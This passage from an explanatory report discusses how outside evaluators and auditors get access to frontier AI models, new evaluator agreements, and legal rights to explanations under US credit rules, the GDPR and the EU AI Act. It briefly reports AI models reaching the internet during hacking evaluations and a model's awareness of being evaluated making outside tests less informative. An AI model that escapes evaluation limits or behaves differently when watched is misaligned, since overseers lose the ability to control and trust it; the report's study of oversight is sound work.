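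Both investigations found stronger evidence of what the model did, and under which conditions, than of why training had produced that behavior. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 got further in explaining the cause because it traced the behavior to badly translated training examples.

### What outside auditors can see and publish

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access for reasons beyond the number of possible queries. Auditors who can only submit inputs cannot study the system's parts separately, and they learn little about how to fix the failures they find. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, trace them inside the model and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Documentation and training data help them decide where to look.

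Companies worry that their models would leak if auditors had this much access. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through a restricted remote interface or in a secure room at the company, under contracts like those that bind auditors in other industries.

AISI's investigation supports Casper and colleagues' main point. The team had much more than black-box access. They could read the models' full written reasoning and run the models with their hacking safeguards off, and a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyse unredacted transcripts. But to explain the behaviour, the team also needed what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, in this case information about training, which the weights alone would not have supplied.

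Testing from outside is also becoming less informative. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to GPT-6 Astra. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo concluded that its tests were somewhat useless because the model was aware of being evaluated.

Scale is another obstacle. After four other incidents in its own hacking evaluations, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search turned up no further case that was similarly severe or worse. An outsider with access only to the model could not repeat that search and would have to trust the result.

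The nonprofit evaluator METR worked under narrow terms until recently. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model with visible reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

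Anthropic announced much broader terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement the company compares to examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

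The right to publish may matter as much as the access. An assessor who finds a developer's explanation unsound can report it under the new terms, whereas readers could not tell which sentences the company had changed under the September terms. Assessors are still limited to the agreed scope, which may exclude training data or systems they need to trace a fault. Their access also depends on agreements with the companies being assessed, so outsiders have no general right to it.

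### Reasons the law requires

Legal duties to explain are older than these agreements and mostly protect the person affected by a decision. An explanation can fail that person by being wrong or by being unusable. If the bank explained its network's refusals with the rule "refuse everyone from district 1", an applicant there with an income of 4 and a debt of 4 would get a clear but wrong reason, since they would have got the loan with a debt of 3. If the bank instead handed over every weight in the network, the explanation would be accurate but useless to most applicants.

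In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "District of residence" could therefore be an adequate statement of the reason for refusing the applicant with income 3 and debt 1, whether or not the bank may lawfully use the district.

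The commentary also suggests that a lender can select the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Both suggested methods are forms of attribution, each with a different reference, and they are easy to apply to a scorecard that adds up separate points for each factor. In the loan network, income and district act together in h2, so the points for each depend on the attribution method. The regulation therefore requires lenders to report faithfully which factors mattered, but not to trace the computation.

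The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

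The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is only plausible, but the court accepted that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the applicant with income 3 and debt 1 that the loan would have been granted in district 0, or in district 1 with an income of 3.2. It can get both answers by running the network again, without interpreting a hidden unit. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that an attribution would be a less reliable basis for such advice.

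Applicants can rarely check an explanation themselves, and a company has an interest in giving a flattering one. The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This lets a public body compare the explanation with the system, but only in a dispute.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision, and considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might comply by explaining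 that a loan officer relied on a score and which considerations decided the case. The article requires an understandable account of the decision, but it is less explicit than the court's ruling about whether that account must match what the model computed.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. The proposal covered the chapter that defines high-risk systems but did not change the date for Article 86, which is in another chapter. If the rules were postponed this way, a bank could argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right until the definition applies.

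*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This duty applies to the developer as a whole, so it does not entitle a refused applicant to a reason. It also does not require a faithful trace of any particular output. How deeply the auditors can investigate a model's behavior will depend on their standards and on whether they get the transcripts, internals and training records that the investigators needed in 2026.
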